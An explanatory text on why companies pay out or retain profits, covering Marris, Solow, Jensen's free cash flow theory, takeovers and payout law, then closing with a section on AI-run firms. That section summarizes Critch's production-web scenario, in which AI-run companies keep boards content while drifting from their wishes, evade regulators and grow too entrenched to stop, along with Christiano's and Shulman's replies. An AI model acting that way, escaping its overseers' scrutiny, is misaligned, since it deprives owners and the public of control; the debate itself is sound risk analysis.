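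### How a takeover threat limits growth

The threat of a takeover also limits what managers can do. Koutsoyiannis writes that the financial limit on growth in Marris's model comes from managers' desire to keep their jobs. If they push growth too far, the share price falls until an outsider can profit by buying the company, replacing them and running it to raise its value.

In the example, an outsider who takes over the company can raise the value of the shares to about $122.50 by cutting growth to 2.3 percent. Suppose the takeover costs $17.50 on top of the market price, in fees and in the premium that shareholders demand. The outsider then gains only if the shares sell for less than $105, so the managers can grow the company at up to 6 percent without risking a takeover. If the extra cost were $2.50, they would have to keep growth to 4 percent. If no one could take the company over, they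 could grow it at 8.4 percent and pay shareholders nothing.

How fast growth-seeking managers expand their companies therefore depends heavily on how expensive the managers are to remove. Marris called the ratio of a company's market value to its assets the valuation ratio. McNutt cites a 1986 finding by Bartley and Boardman that companies with low valuation ratios were more likely to be taken over. The next view concerns how well takeovers discipline managers in general.

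### Solow's objection

Robert Solow debated these ideas with Galbraith and Marris in the magazine *The Public Interest* in 1967 and 1968. He returned to them in *Some Implications of Alternative Criteria for the Firm* (Solow, 1971), where he warned that a large firm may not maximize anything, because its departments and committees want different things and get by on rules of thumb. His main objection was that even if some firms seek growth and others seek value, an outsider may be unable to tell them apart, since both respond to events in much the same way.

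In the example above, if the owners require a return of 11 percent instead of 10, a company run for value cuts its growth from about 2.3 percent to about 1 percent. If a takeover still costs $17.50, a company whose managers want growth slows from 6 percent to about 5.4 percent. Both companies slow down when capital becomes more expensive, as textbooks say a value-maximizing company should.

The difference in their growth rates doesn't settle the matter, because companies also differ in their opportunities. Suppose another company has a profit rate of 10.35% − 0.417g². Its rate starts lower but falls much less as it grows. At 6 percent growth, which is the best possible choice for this company, it also earns 10.2 percent, pays out $4.20 and is worth $105. Its accounts and share price are identical to those of the first company, which has cost its owners $17.50 by growing too fast.

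Managers may see no conflict between their own aims and those of investors. Baker (1979), in *Growth and Valuation in 'Managerial' Theory*, modelled managers who look far ahead and think of growth as a range of possible future dividends, and found no general reason to expect them to sense such a conflict.

Solow's objection is a good one. A high reinvestment rate alone doesn't establish whether managers are taking advantage of owners. To tell the two companies apart, an observer would have to know what happens to the share price if growth slows. The price of the company that grew too fast should rise, and the other's should fall. The next important work on the subject included some evidence of this kind.

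### Jensen's free cash flow theory

In 1986 Jensen narrowed the argument to companies with a lot of free cash flow, the cash left over after a company has funded its good projects. He expected the conflict over payouts to be worst there. A mature company with plenty of cash and few good projects can spend without investors' approval, while a young company that can't fund all its good projects has to ask investors for money, and they can examine its plans first.

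Jensen thought a company's managers would resist paying out the cash because a payout leaves them with less to control and makes them more likely to need outside money later, which brings scrutiny. Like Baumol and Galbraith, he linked growth to managers' power and pay. He added that companies often reward middle managers with promotion, so the companies need to keep creating new positions. Jensen also cited Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies, which concluded that their managers were maximizing the purchasing power available to management instead of the value of the company.

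Jensen argued that competition often does least to prevent this sort of waste in the activities that produce the most free cash flow, since a company usually has so much spare cash because its rivals can't easily compete its profits away.

### Why debt binds managers more than a dividend

Managers could reassure owners by promising a permanently higher dividend, but they can cut it later. The share price would probably fall if they did, but shareholders can't sue for the missing money. Lenders, however, can take a company to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. Jensen therefore proposed that companies with too much cash borrow heavily and give the proceeds to shareholders, or give them bonds in exchange for some of their shares.

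The company from the previous section has $10 of free cash flow every year, pays out $6 and banks $4 for ever. Its shares are worth $60 to owners who require a 10 percent return. If it gives its shareholders $40 of bonds that pay 10 percent interest, in exchange for some of their shares, it owes $4 a year in interest, and the managers can no longer bank that money. If they go on paying $6 in dividends, the owners have $40 in bonds and $60 in shares, and have recovered the full $100.

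This ignores taxes and the risk of bankruptcy, which rises with debt. The managers might also cut the $6 dividend, and the owners would need a larger swap to protect it. Jensen accepted that debt has costs, and didn't recommend using it to discipline managers at fast-growing companies with good projects and no free cash flow. For companies that needed to shrink, he thought the danger of missing a payment was useful because it gave managers a reason to make cuts that everyone inside the company would otherwise resist.

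Jensen cited more than a dozen studies of how share prices respond when companies announce changes in their financing. When companies issued debt in exchange for ordinary shares, their share prices rose by an average of 21.9 percent over two days. When they did the reverse, prices fell by 9.9 percent. This fits the theory, but taxes also favour debt, and investors may take a company's willingness to borrow as a sign that its managers expect good profits. Jensen agreed that taxes explained part of the result, but noted that prices also rose in some exchanges with no tax advantage.

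### The oil industry

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies expanded because they expected prices to keep rising. Then demand fell, while interest rates and the cost of exploration went up. The industry had too many refineries and too much oil in reserve, but still made a lot of money from oil it had already found. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the top 200 American companies in one survey.

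In Jensen's account, oil company managers kept exploring instead of returning spare cash to shareholders, although estimates of the industry's average return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents of present value per dollar spent on exploration and development. They also bought companies in businesses they didn't understand. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric and the office-equipment maker Vydec. Jensen ranked these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade and attributed this partly to bad luck. He noted that buying a company at least puts cash in the hands of that company's shareholders, whereas drilling a bad well doesn't. Such purchases count towards net payout for owners as a group, though Exxon's own shareholders lost money on them.

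The most useful evidence comes from share prices. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration and development, and to rise when it announced less. Industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced higher investment. Investors evidently thought that the oil companies were growing too fast and the industrial companies weren't, a difference that Solow's outsider can't see in a company's accounts. Investors could have been wrong about oil, but they had reason to judge carefully because their own money was at stake.

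Takeovers and takeover threats then forced the industry to shrink. Jensen put shareholders' gains from three mergers, including Chevron's purchase of Gulf, at more than $17 billion. Phillips, Unocal and Arco stayed independent but bought back between 25 and 53 percent of their shares, raised dividends and cut spending, and their shareholders gained 20 to 35 percent. Diamond Shamrock also reorganized, but it cut its cash dividend by 43 percent and planned to spend $100 million a year more on exploration. Its market value fell 2 percent on the day it announced the reorganization.

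*A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, by Lambrecht and Myers, gives the American defence industry after the Cold War as another example of an industry that shrank through takeovers. But oil is close to an ideal case for Jensen, with huge profits from old investments and poor prospects for new ones, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Parts of his theory are also hard to disprove. It predicts that takeover targets will be either badly run companies or very successful ones that refuse to pay out their cash, which covers a wide range of companies. The later section on what managers have done with money they could keep covers the statistical tests of waste.

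### How the argument stands now

Jensen's theory is now part of standard finance. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on conflicts between managers and owners the cornerstone of modern corporate finance and credits him with changing how American companies are run. DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, say that he radically changed how economists understand payouts.

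They also point out that mature companies at the stage of distributing cash dominate the American stock market, whether measured by value or by earnings. This makes the theory more important, because Jensen thought the conflict would be worst in such companies. In an earlier survey, *Corporate Payout Policy*, DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner concluded that the need to distribute free cash flow, together with agency costs and the difficulty of valuing shares when managers know more than investors, explains the main features of real payouts quite well, including their enormous size.

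The size of payouts is hard to reconcile with the view that managers simply hold on to profits. Kahle and Stulz (2020), in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, found that, after adjusting for inflation, American public industrial companies paid out more than three times as much per year from 2000 to 2019 as from 1971 to 1999, partly because they paid out a larger share of their free cash flow. Jensen expected companies that needed to shrink to put it off until a crisis forced them, and he relied on lenders and hostile bidders to create one. Perhaps those remedies worked, or perhaps managers were never as reluctant to pay out profits as he believed.

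## The view that markets and law make companies pay

American public companies pay out a lot of money even though their managers supposedly want to keep it. One explanation is that managers have limited choice. Investors and rival owners can penalize them for holding on to cash, and in some cases the law sets a minimum payout.

### Sending companies back to investors

In *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends* (1984), the law professor Frank Easterbrook began by pointing out that companies often pay dividends and raise new money at about the same time. This looked wasteful, because shareholders owe tax on the dividend and banks charge fees for selling new shares or bonds. A company that needed money could avoid both costs by skipping the dividend.

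His first explanation was that paying dividends forces companies to seek new money, and investors examine the managers before supplying it. Existing shareholders rarely do this themselves, because a shareholder with 1 percent of a company who spends $1,000 investigating its managers pays the whole cost and gets 1 percent of any benefit. A new investor hasn't paid yet, so she can offer less or refuse if she thinks the managers will waste her money. Existing shareholders benefit from her caution without paying for it.

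Suppose the small company with $10 of profit and 110 shares wants to spend $10 on a second machine worth only $7. If it keeps its profit, it can buy the machine without any outsider's agreement. If it pays the $10 out to shareholders, it has to sell $10 of new shares to buy the machine. Well-informed buyers will pay about 88 cents a share, compared with 91 cents if the machine were worth its cost, and the managers will have to explain the difference.

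The weakness of this mechanism is that the board decides whether to pay the dividend. Goshen, in *Shareholder Dividend Options* (1995), objects that managers who want to avoid inspection can cut or cancel it. He thinks a reputation for steady dividends partly solves the problem, because cutting the dividend at a company with a long record would lower the share price by more than the managers could gain. This deterrent doesn't apply to a company that has never paid a dividend, because it has no such reputation.

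Goshen also gives figures suggesting that new shareholders seldom get to inspect anything. From 1981 to 1991, American companies paid for about 75 percent of their new investment from their own cash flow and bought back more shares than they issued. On average, a listed company sold additional shares only once every 18.5 years.

Easterbrook's second explanation was that paying out profit and borrowing again stops lenders from gaining at the shareholders' expense. Lenders set their interest rate based on how much debt a company has. If the company then keeps its profits, debt becomes a smaller part of its funding and the loans become safer, but the lenders still collect the original rate.

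### How often companies raise the money they pay out

Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz (2024), in *Financing Payouts*, studied 11,557 American public companies from 1989 to 2019, leaving out financial firms and utilities. In an average year, 43 percent of the companies that paid dividends or bought back shares also raised money by issuing debt or shares. That money covered 31 percent of all payouts.

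Some of these companies could have paid from their own cash and borrowed for another reason. To allow for this, Farre-Mensa and colleagues compared each company's payouts with its free cash flow, any reduction in its cash holdings and the money it received when employees bought shares. Companies could not have made about 25 percent of all payouts without outside money. The total shortfall was just as large when measured over five years, so companies were doing more than keeping dividends steady through a bad year. Nearly two-thirds of the companies that financed a payout in one year did so again in at least two of the next five.

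Easterbrook was therefore right that companies often pay shareholders and raise new money at the same time. The evidence that they do so to submit to inspection by investors is much weaker.

Debt financed 30 percent of payouts, while new shares sold by companies financed less than 3 percent, so almost all the outside money came from lenders. Lenders do examine a company, but mainly to see whether it will repay them. They may not care if a very profitable company wastes a tenth of its profit.

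Companies with moderate sales growth were the most likely to borrow for buybacks. The companies Jensen worried about, those with slow growth and few opportunities, tended to pay from their own cash, so they could make payouts without raising money from investors.

Taxes explain a good part of the borrowing too. Until the end of 2017, American companies owed extra tax when they brought foreign profits home, and many borrowed in the United States to pay shareholders instead. Companies that had faced this tax borrowed to fund 39.9 percent of their buybacks between 2010 and 2017, but only 17.6 percent in 2018 and 2019, after Congress changed the rules. Among other companies the share hardly changed, from 32.4 to 33.6 percent.

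The pattern fits Easterbrook's second explanation better. Farre-Mensa and colleagues describe a company with $30 of debt, $70 of equity and $15 in cash that earns $10 and needs to invest all of it. If it does nothing else, debt falls from 30 percent of its funding to 27.3 percent. It can keep debt and cash at their original proportions by borrowing $3.53 and paying out half of that. They found that the typical company that borrowed for a buyback started with debt about 5 percentage points below the level they predicted for a company of its kind, and ended up slightly above it. They don't rule out that companies also want the scrutiny, but say this motive is very hard to identify in the data.

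Borrowing to fund payouts also affects how much money leaves companies altogether. When a company borrows $10 and pays it to shareholders, the money comes from lenders. The company's own profits reach people only later, when it pays interest and repays the loan.

### The threat of a takeover

A company that never needs new money can still attract a buyer. Manne, in *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965, reprinted in 2009), argued that control of a company is a valuable asset in itself and that many mergers happen because someone wants to buy that control. His argument depends on share prices closely reflecting how well managers perform, so that waste lowers the price and attracts the kind of bidder who limited growth in Marris's model. Manne's answer to Berle and Means was that small shareholders who can't control the managers themselves can sell their shares to someone who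 will.

Goshen adds that a bidder has to allow for failure. She will bid only if the gain from fixing the company, multiplied by her chance of success, is more than the bid will cost her. The previous section's example had a company worth $122.50 if well run, and a takeover that cost $17.50. If she has to spend the $17.50 whether or not she succeeds, the managers' freedom depends on her chances as follows:

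| Bidder's chance of success | Share value at which a bid starts to pay | Fastest growth without a bid | Payout in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $105.00 | 6.0% | $4.20 |
| One in two | $87.50 | 6.9% | about $2.70 |
| One in five | $35.00 | 8.1% | about $0.70 |

Managers can therefore protect themselves without making a takeover impossible. Goshen wrote that by 1995, new defensive tactics and state anti-takeover laws had already made takeovers much less likely to succeed.

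People also disagreed about whether bidders targeted the right companies. Bhide (1988) quotes Commons, a former chairman of the oil company Natomas, who said that most of the recent major targets had been successful or reasonably well managed. His claim counts against the theory that takeovers punish bad managers, but less so against Jensen's theory, because Jensen expected some targets to be successful companies that refused to pay out their cash.

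Takeovers can affect payouts even when they are rare. In *A Lintner Model of Dividends and Managerial Rents* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2010), managers try to take as much as they can for themselves, but know that outside shareholders will step in if they take too much. As a result, dividends and the managers' own takings rise and fall together. These managers don't care about shareholders, but they pay dividends every year because they believe shareholders could act.

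### Why anyone who can end waste may profit from it

DeAngelo and Karpoff treat takeovers as one case of what they call opportunity-cost pressure, an idea they take from Ronald Coase's work on pollution. Suppose a factory has the right to dump waste in a river, and people downstream would pay more for clean water than the factory saves by dumping. Dumping then costs the factory the money those people would have paid it to stop. If the two sides can bargain freely, they will agree on a clean river.

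The same reasoning applies to the company that generates $10 a year for ever but pays out only $6. Its shares sell for $60 and would be worth $100 if it paid out everything. A buyer who offers $75 for the whole company and changes the policy gains $25, while the old shareholders gain $15. The shareholders could instead replace the board, or offer the managers $5 to pay out the full amount. As long as the waste continues, the potential buyer, the shareholders and the managers are each giving up a share of the $40 increase in value. DeAngelo and Karpoff list activist shareholders, board supervision and managers' incentive pay as other sources of pressure.

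DeAngelo and Karpoff say every company would distribute full value if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, a change that would recover $40 won't happen if it costs more than that to arrange. A shareholder with 1 percent can gain at most 40 cents, so he has little reason to start a campaign unless others share the cost. DeAngelo and Karpoff also repeat the economist Harold Demsetz's warning that bargaining costs are real costs, like labour and capital. Leaving $40 of waste alone is cheaper than spending $50 to recover it.

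Under Miller and Modigliani's theorem, all dividend policies are equally good, so nobody gains by changing one and this pressure would not exist.

When bargaining is expensive, who starts with the legal right to decide affects the outcome. At most American companies, the board starts with the right to keep the profit, and shareholders have to bear the cost of changing that.

### Shareholders' legal rights in different countries

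If legal rights matter this much, payouts should differ between countries. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues tested this in *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (2000). They used data on about 4,000 companies in 33 countries to compare two models of why companies pay dividends.

In the outcome model, companies pay dividends because minority shareholders can force them to, for example by voting against the directors or suing. Stronger shareholder rights should then go with higher dividends. In the substitute model, companies pay to earn a reputation for treating small shareholders decently, because they hope to sell more shares later. They need this reputation most where the law protects shareholders badly, so weaker rights should go with higher dividends. Goshen's argument about steady dividends is close to the substitute model.

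The data supported the outcome model. Companies paid higher dividends in countries that protected minority shareholders better. In those countries, fast-growing companies also paid less than slow-growing ones, as expected if they had better uses for the money. Where protection was poor, dividends didn't fall with growth. La Porta and his colleagues concluded that shareholders with strong rights will wait for their money while a company has good investments, whereas those with weak rights take whatever dividends they can get.

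Countries with strong shareholder rights differ from others in many ways, so a comparison at one point in time can't establish that the rights caused the dividends. But the result on growth is harder to explain by a general difference between rich and poor countries. It also fits with common sense, since a shareholder can be patient if she expects to be able to collect later.

### What courts will order

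The most famous American lawsuit over a dividend is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. In 1916 the company had more than $50 million in cash and had made nearly $60 million in the past year. Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares, announced that the company would stop paying special dividends but continue its regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. It would also build a huge new plant and cut the price of its cars from $440 to $360. John and Horace Dodge, brothers who owned a tenth of the shares, sued.

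The court ordered the company to pay about $19.3 million. It said that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and it held against Ford his public statements, which suggested that the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. But the court refused to stop the new plant, saying that judges are not business experts. Ford could probably have kept much more of the money if he had said that expansion would make shareholders richer. He received 58 percent of the dividend, and in 1919 he bought out the other shareholders, so none remained who could sue him.

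Shareholders of large listed companies have been less successful. Under the rule Goshen describes, courts will order a dividend only if the directors have acted fraudulently, in bad faith or with gross mismanagement. A shareholder who argues that the company is making bad investments has almost no chance of winning. Goshen, citing a 1987 book by Merritt Fox, says that no American court had ordered a listed company controlled by its managers to raise the dividend on its ordinary shares in the past hundred years. He classes *Dodge* with cases about closely held companies, which courts treat more like partnerships.

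Goshen wanted the law to take the payout decision away from managers. Each year, each shareholder would choose how much of her part of the profit to take in cash and how much to leave in the company in return for new shares. If shareholders thought the company's projects were poor, most would take the cash and the managers would have less to invest. He thought tax was the main reason companies didn't offer this choice voluntarily, since shareholders would owe it even if they chose shares.

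### Rules that force money out

A few laws put direct pressure on companies or funds to distribute money. The US accumulated earnings tax applies to companies that keep profits so that their shareholders can avoid income tax on dividends. The tax is 20 percent of what the company has kept beyond the reasonable needs of its business, on top of ordinary corporate tax. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 without justifying it. A company that wrongly keeps $1 million above its allowance owes $200,000, but it doesn't have to distribute the rest.

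Companies avoid the tax by showing that they are keeping the money for reasonable needs, which include future expansion if the plans are specific and realistic. In practice the tax is mostly a risk for small, closely held companies with idle cash, because it is hard to prove that a listed company with thousands of owners keeps its profits to save them tax. It has little effect on a company that always has another project to fund. In 1936 Congress went further and taxed undistributed profits generally, an experiment covered in a later section.

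Brazil's 1976 company law entitles shareholders to a compulsory dividend, and each company's bylaws can set the amount. If the bylaws don't set one, the company has to pay half of its adjusted net profit. Shareholders who later amend such bylaws to add a figure can't set it below 25 percent, but a company can write a lower figure into its bylaws from the start. Management can also suspend the dividend by telling the shareholders' meeting that the company can't afford it. The company then has to hold the money in a special reserve and pay it when its finances improve, unless losses use it up first.

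The United States imposes a stricter rule on real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pay little or no corporate tax. To keep this treatment, a trust must distribute at least 90 percent of its taxable income each year, not counting capital gains. It therefore has to raise money from investors whenever it wants to grow much, which is roughly the effect Easterbrook thought dividends had. But taxable income is lower than cash flow, because the trust can deduct depreciation on buildings without spending any cash. The tax authorities have also let listed trusts pay much of a dividend in new shares if shareholders can ask for cash. And a trust that wants to keep its profits can give up its tax status and pay corporate tax.

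American private foundations have no shareholders, but they must spend about 5 percent of the value of their investments on charitable purposes each year or pay a 30 percent tax on the shortfall. Congress made this rule to stop them from accumulating tax-free income indefinitely without giving any away. Because the requirement is based on assets rather than income, it is harder to avoid by reporting low profits. A foundation can still grow indefinitely, since one that earns 8 percent a year and spends 5 percent grows by about 3 percent. Reasonable administrative costs count toward the required spending, and so can grants to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

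English law once limited how long a trust could reinvest its income. The limit was a response to the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797 and left most of his fortune of about £600,000 in trust. His trustees were to reinvest the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, then divide the fund among certain descendants. The courts upheld the will. Parliament feared how large such a fund might become, and in 1800 it passed the Accumulations Act, which limited reinvestment by new trusts to a few fixed periods, such as 21 years after the donor's death.

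The last of the relevant descendants died in 1856. At 5 percent a year the £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million, but bad management and decades of legal costs left the heirs much less. Parliament removed the limits for most new trusts in 2009, though it kept them for charities. Even while the limits applied, they covered only income that a trust received. A trust could own shares in a company that paid no dividend, and the company could reinvest its profits for as long as its directors liked.

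### The complaint that companies pay too much

Many critics think these pressures have worked too well. Bhide reports that in the 1980s Plank, the chairman of the oil company Apache, complained that most hostile takeovers sacrificed long-term value for short-term gain. The economist William Lazonick made the best-known recent version of the argument in *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014). The 449 large companies he studied, all listed continuously from 2003 to 2012, spent 54 percent of their profits on buybacks and 37 percent on dividends. He argued that this left little for new products or higher wages.

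Lazonick blamed the way companies pay their executives. If most of a chief executive's pay comes in shares and share options, he gains from a buyback that raises the share price, even if spending the money on research would have left the company better off in ten years. Lazonick thought American companies had once kept their profits and reinvested them, but had since turned to cutting staff and distributing the savings. In his view, employees and taxpayers also take risks to make a company succeed, so shareholders aren't the only people with a claim on what it earns.

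The usual reply is that his figures leave out money that flows back into companies. When Fried and Wang subtracted newly issued shares, their estimate for a similar group of companies fell by nearly half. Investors can also put what they receive into younger companies with better projects. Companies also deduct wages and most research spending before calculating profit, so one that pays out 91 percent of its profit may still be spending heavily on both.

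Farre-Mensa and colleagues' results also count against a simple version of the complaint. Many companies that made large payouts were growing and borrowed to fund the payouts, so they didn't have to choose between paying shareholders and investing. Lazonick's supporters could fairly answer that the companies might have used the borrowed money to invest more, and that the debt will limit what they can do later.

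There is better evidence for the narrower complaint that companies favour the short term when they are close to missing an earnings forecast. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (2016), compared companies that were about to just miss analysts' forecasts of earnings per share with companies that were about to just beat them. A buyback can help a company meet the forecast because it spreads the profit across fewer shares. The companies about to miss were much more likely to buy back shares for this purpose, and they went on to cut employment and investment. Since the two groups were otherwise similar, the buybacks probably caused some of the cuts. But most companies in most quarters aren't that close to a forecast, and the cuts harmed shareholders only if the abandoned projects were worth more than they cost.

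## The view that AI-run firms would reinvest without end, and the replies

In all the arguments so far, people run the company, and sooner or later they want money they can spend. Even Marris's managers, who sacrifice dividends for growth, want the salaries that growth brings. An AI system in charge of a company's money may have no use for a salary. Several writers have worried that companies run by such systems would reinvest forever and pay nothing out to people. They mostly argue through imagined futures, without models or data, so their argument depends on whether each step in the story follows from the one before.

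### The battery company

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes technology will improve people's lives, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the profit or the battery for some purpose outside the business.

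Then the company replaces these people one at a time. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, replaces the inventor. Robots replace the workers, and an algorithm that runs businesses replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profit, so shareholders have reason to approve it. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm replaces the company's owners. Finally the human customers disappear, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials from place to place. If this happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies that sold to one another. They would build mines, railways and factories. The economy would show all the usual signs of growth, but Alexander called the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

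Replacing the owners is harder to explain than replacing the staff. Shareholders gain when robots do the work more cheaply, but they have no reason to give up their own shares. To get those shares, the fund has to buy them, and the money goes to people.

### Whether humans would remain the owners

Alexander doubted that the economy could lose its human purpose except by accident. One such accident would be a loop between two companies. The first makes mining robots from steel and sells them for money or cheap steel. The second uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or cheap robots.

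Suppose a robot takes 2 tons of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 3 tons before it wears out. Ten robots yield enough steel to build 15 more, and those 15 yield enough for 22. The two companies can grow like this until the ore runs out, whether or not any person wants steel. Alexander didn't know if a whole economy could form such a loop, but he noted that one such loop would be enough.

He objected that the first companies had to sell to people. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, so every company's business should trace back to something a person wants. A rich person could pay to set up a loop of companies that served nobody, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to.

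He applied the same reasoning to ownership. People put up the money for the first companies. If those companies invest in others, which invest in others again, people still own the whole chain through the first companies. He concluded that humans should always be the "stockholders of last resort", but added in brackets, "is this right?"

He seems mostly right about who would own the companies. People stop owning shares if they sell them, give them away or have them taken, and those who sell at least get money in return. Alexander imagined a possible exception, in which a philanthropist sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research and the charity holds wealth on nobody's behalf. He thought such organizations would have influence only in proportion to their money.

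But people can own the whole chain and still not get paid. Suppose a woman owns a fund, the fund owns Company B, and B owns Company C, which earns $10. If C pays half its profit to B, B pays half of that to the fund, and the fund pays her half of what it receives, she gets $1.25. If any of the three is sure to keep everything forever, she gets nothing, and sensible buyers won't pay for her stake either.

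Alexander also worried that if a hundred companies stand between a raw-material producer and any human customer, and each slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the producer may end up serving a very strange purpose. For illustration, if each company preserved 99 percent of what mattered, only about 37 percent would remain after a hundred steps. He mentioned plans to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in market prices, and he wasn't sure whose needs those would serve. But the errors don't have to compound like this, because a company can refuse to buy what it can't use.

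He didn't expect any of this to happen. He thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, told a similar story driven by competition.

In Critch's story, technology companies start selling software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including directing staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest and begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robot-run manufacturing. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing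 from outside. The companies replace their remaining workers and give them generous retirement packages.

The companies also sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to show in court that they harm anyone. Each company aims, roughly, to maximize production in its industry, but nobody can read its actual objective, which is buried in software that developers trained to produce good business results. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended for anyone to stop them. They use up farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

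Critch told several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, while countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, because competition removes whoever is slower. He therefore thought that fixing or shutting down a particular company or AI system might not help.

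### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they serve want), replied in the comments under Critch's post. He asked why any of these companies would aim at production. Shareholders, he argued, want production for what it brings them. If every AI system in a company works for the shareholders, he asked, when does that further aim disappear, and why can the company no longer distribute its resources to them?

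He accepted much of the story. A company that served its shareholders well would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible. Competition would lead it to save and invest heavily. In the extreme case, he said, we could predict what all the machines do just by working out the most efficient investment, but we couldn't tell from that who gets the proceeds.

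The earlier example of an AI-run firm that turned $100 into about $1,745 over thirty years shows why. In year twenty-nine, its factories look the same whether it is about to pay its owners or will never pay them, because a loyal company and a disloyal one would both invest heavily up to that point.

Christiano also denied that the companies in the story were maximizing profit. He took profit to mean real resources delivered to shareholders, and these companies delivered none. Accountants define profit differently, but his point holds for any company that is supposed to work for its owners.

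He then asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board that the company was ceasing to benefit people and ask for help. If it worked for people, he argued, the outcome would be a catastrophe by its own standards too. If food and oxygen ran short, it should put as much effort into securing them as other machines put into securing electricity. He also saw no reason why it couldn't keep accumulating resources while letting shareholders decide how to use them.

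Christiano thought the machines could come to value production for its own sake in two ways. Someone who wanted production as a means might hand control to an AI system that pursued it as an end, which would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or the companies might jointly come to pursue a goal that none of their AI systems had individually, but Critch hadn't described how this would happen. Christiano also considered the argument that companies have to invest everything to survive, but he thought looking after people would cost far too little to threaten a company's survival. He expected competition to do more harm through wars and insecure property.

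### Boards that stop checking

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. An AI chief executive could serve its board very well but imperfectly, and small failures compound. He said Christiano's argument treats a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

He then described how a board might lose control. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards can't reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

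Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival companies each earn $10 while both boards regularly check their AI systems' decisions. If only one board stops checking, its company earns $13 and the other earns $5. If both stop, each company earns $9, because the AI systems make costly choices that the boards would have blocked. Each company earns more if its board stops checking, whatever its rival does, so both boards stop and each company earns $9 instead of $10. Critch thought researchers should work on ways for companies to strike bargains that would prevent this.

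Christiano wasn't persuaded that this was mainly a bargaining problem. He said that an AI system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of the misalignment he was trying to prevent. An assistant who takes someone's belongings and won't return them on request isn't working for that person, even if constant supervision would have stopped him. Another participant asked why the AI chief executives themselves wouldn't propose an agreement to their boards.

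Critch answered that the parts of each company or country devoted to production might cooperate with one another better than whole societies do, because production is a simpler goal than human welfare. Christiano asked for a concrete case. Suppose America and China both make widgets. An American widget maker that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that charged for it, and charging for it would also benefit America. So he couldn't see why the two industries would cooperate against the countries they belong to. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. The discussion ended there, and Critch planned to write more about it.

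Critch's account explains fairly well how boards could lose track of what their companies do, but less well why the companies would stop paying their shareholders. A board that meets once a year can still tell its AI chief executive to pay out 5 percent of the company's assets, and that instruction doesn't slow down any other decision. The payout does leave the company with less to invest than a rival that pays nothing, so Critch's case depends on how much that disadvantage matters.

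### What governments would do

Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, argued that governments would step in, because large powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. By his figures, the US economy was more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion combined with those of its NATO allies and Japan. China's was more than $14 trillion, and the world's was more than $130 trillion.

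If their AI advisers didn't hide the danger, leaders would hear that competition between companies was about to kill everyone, including them. Only a few governments would have to agree on a slowdown, and they could give up some growth and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought these governments would have the same sort of motive that has kept them from destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He allowed that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. He also thought that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

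Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity went extinct.

Shulman's argument is about survival, and leaders who would act to save their own lives might not act to get shareholders a dividend. But getting companies to pay shareholders is much easier than stopping a worldwide race. A government that can still tax companies could give its citizens part of the profits, whatever the companies' dividend policies.

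### Relative and absolute disempowerment

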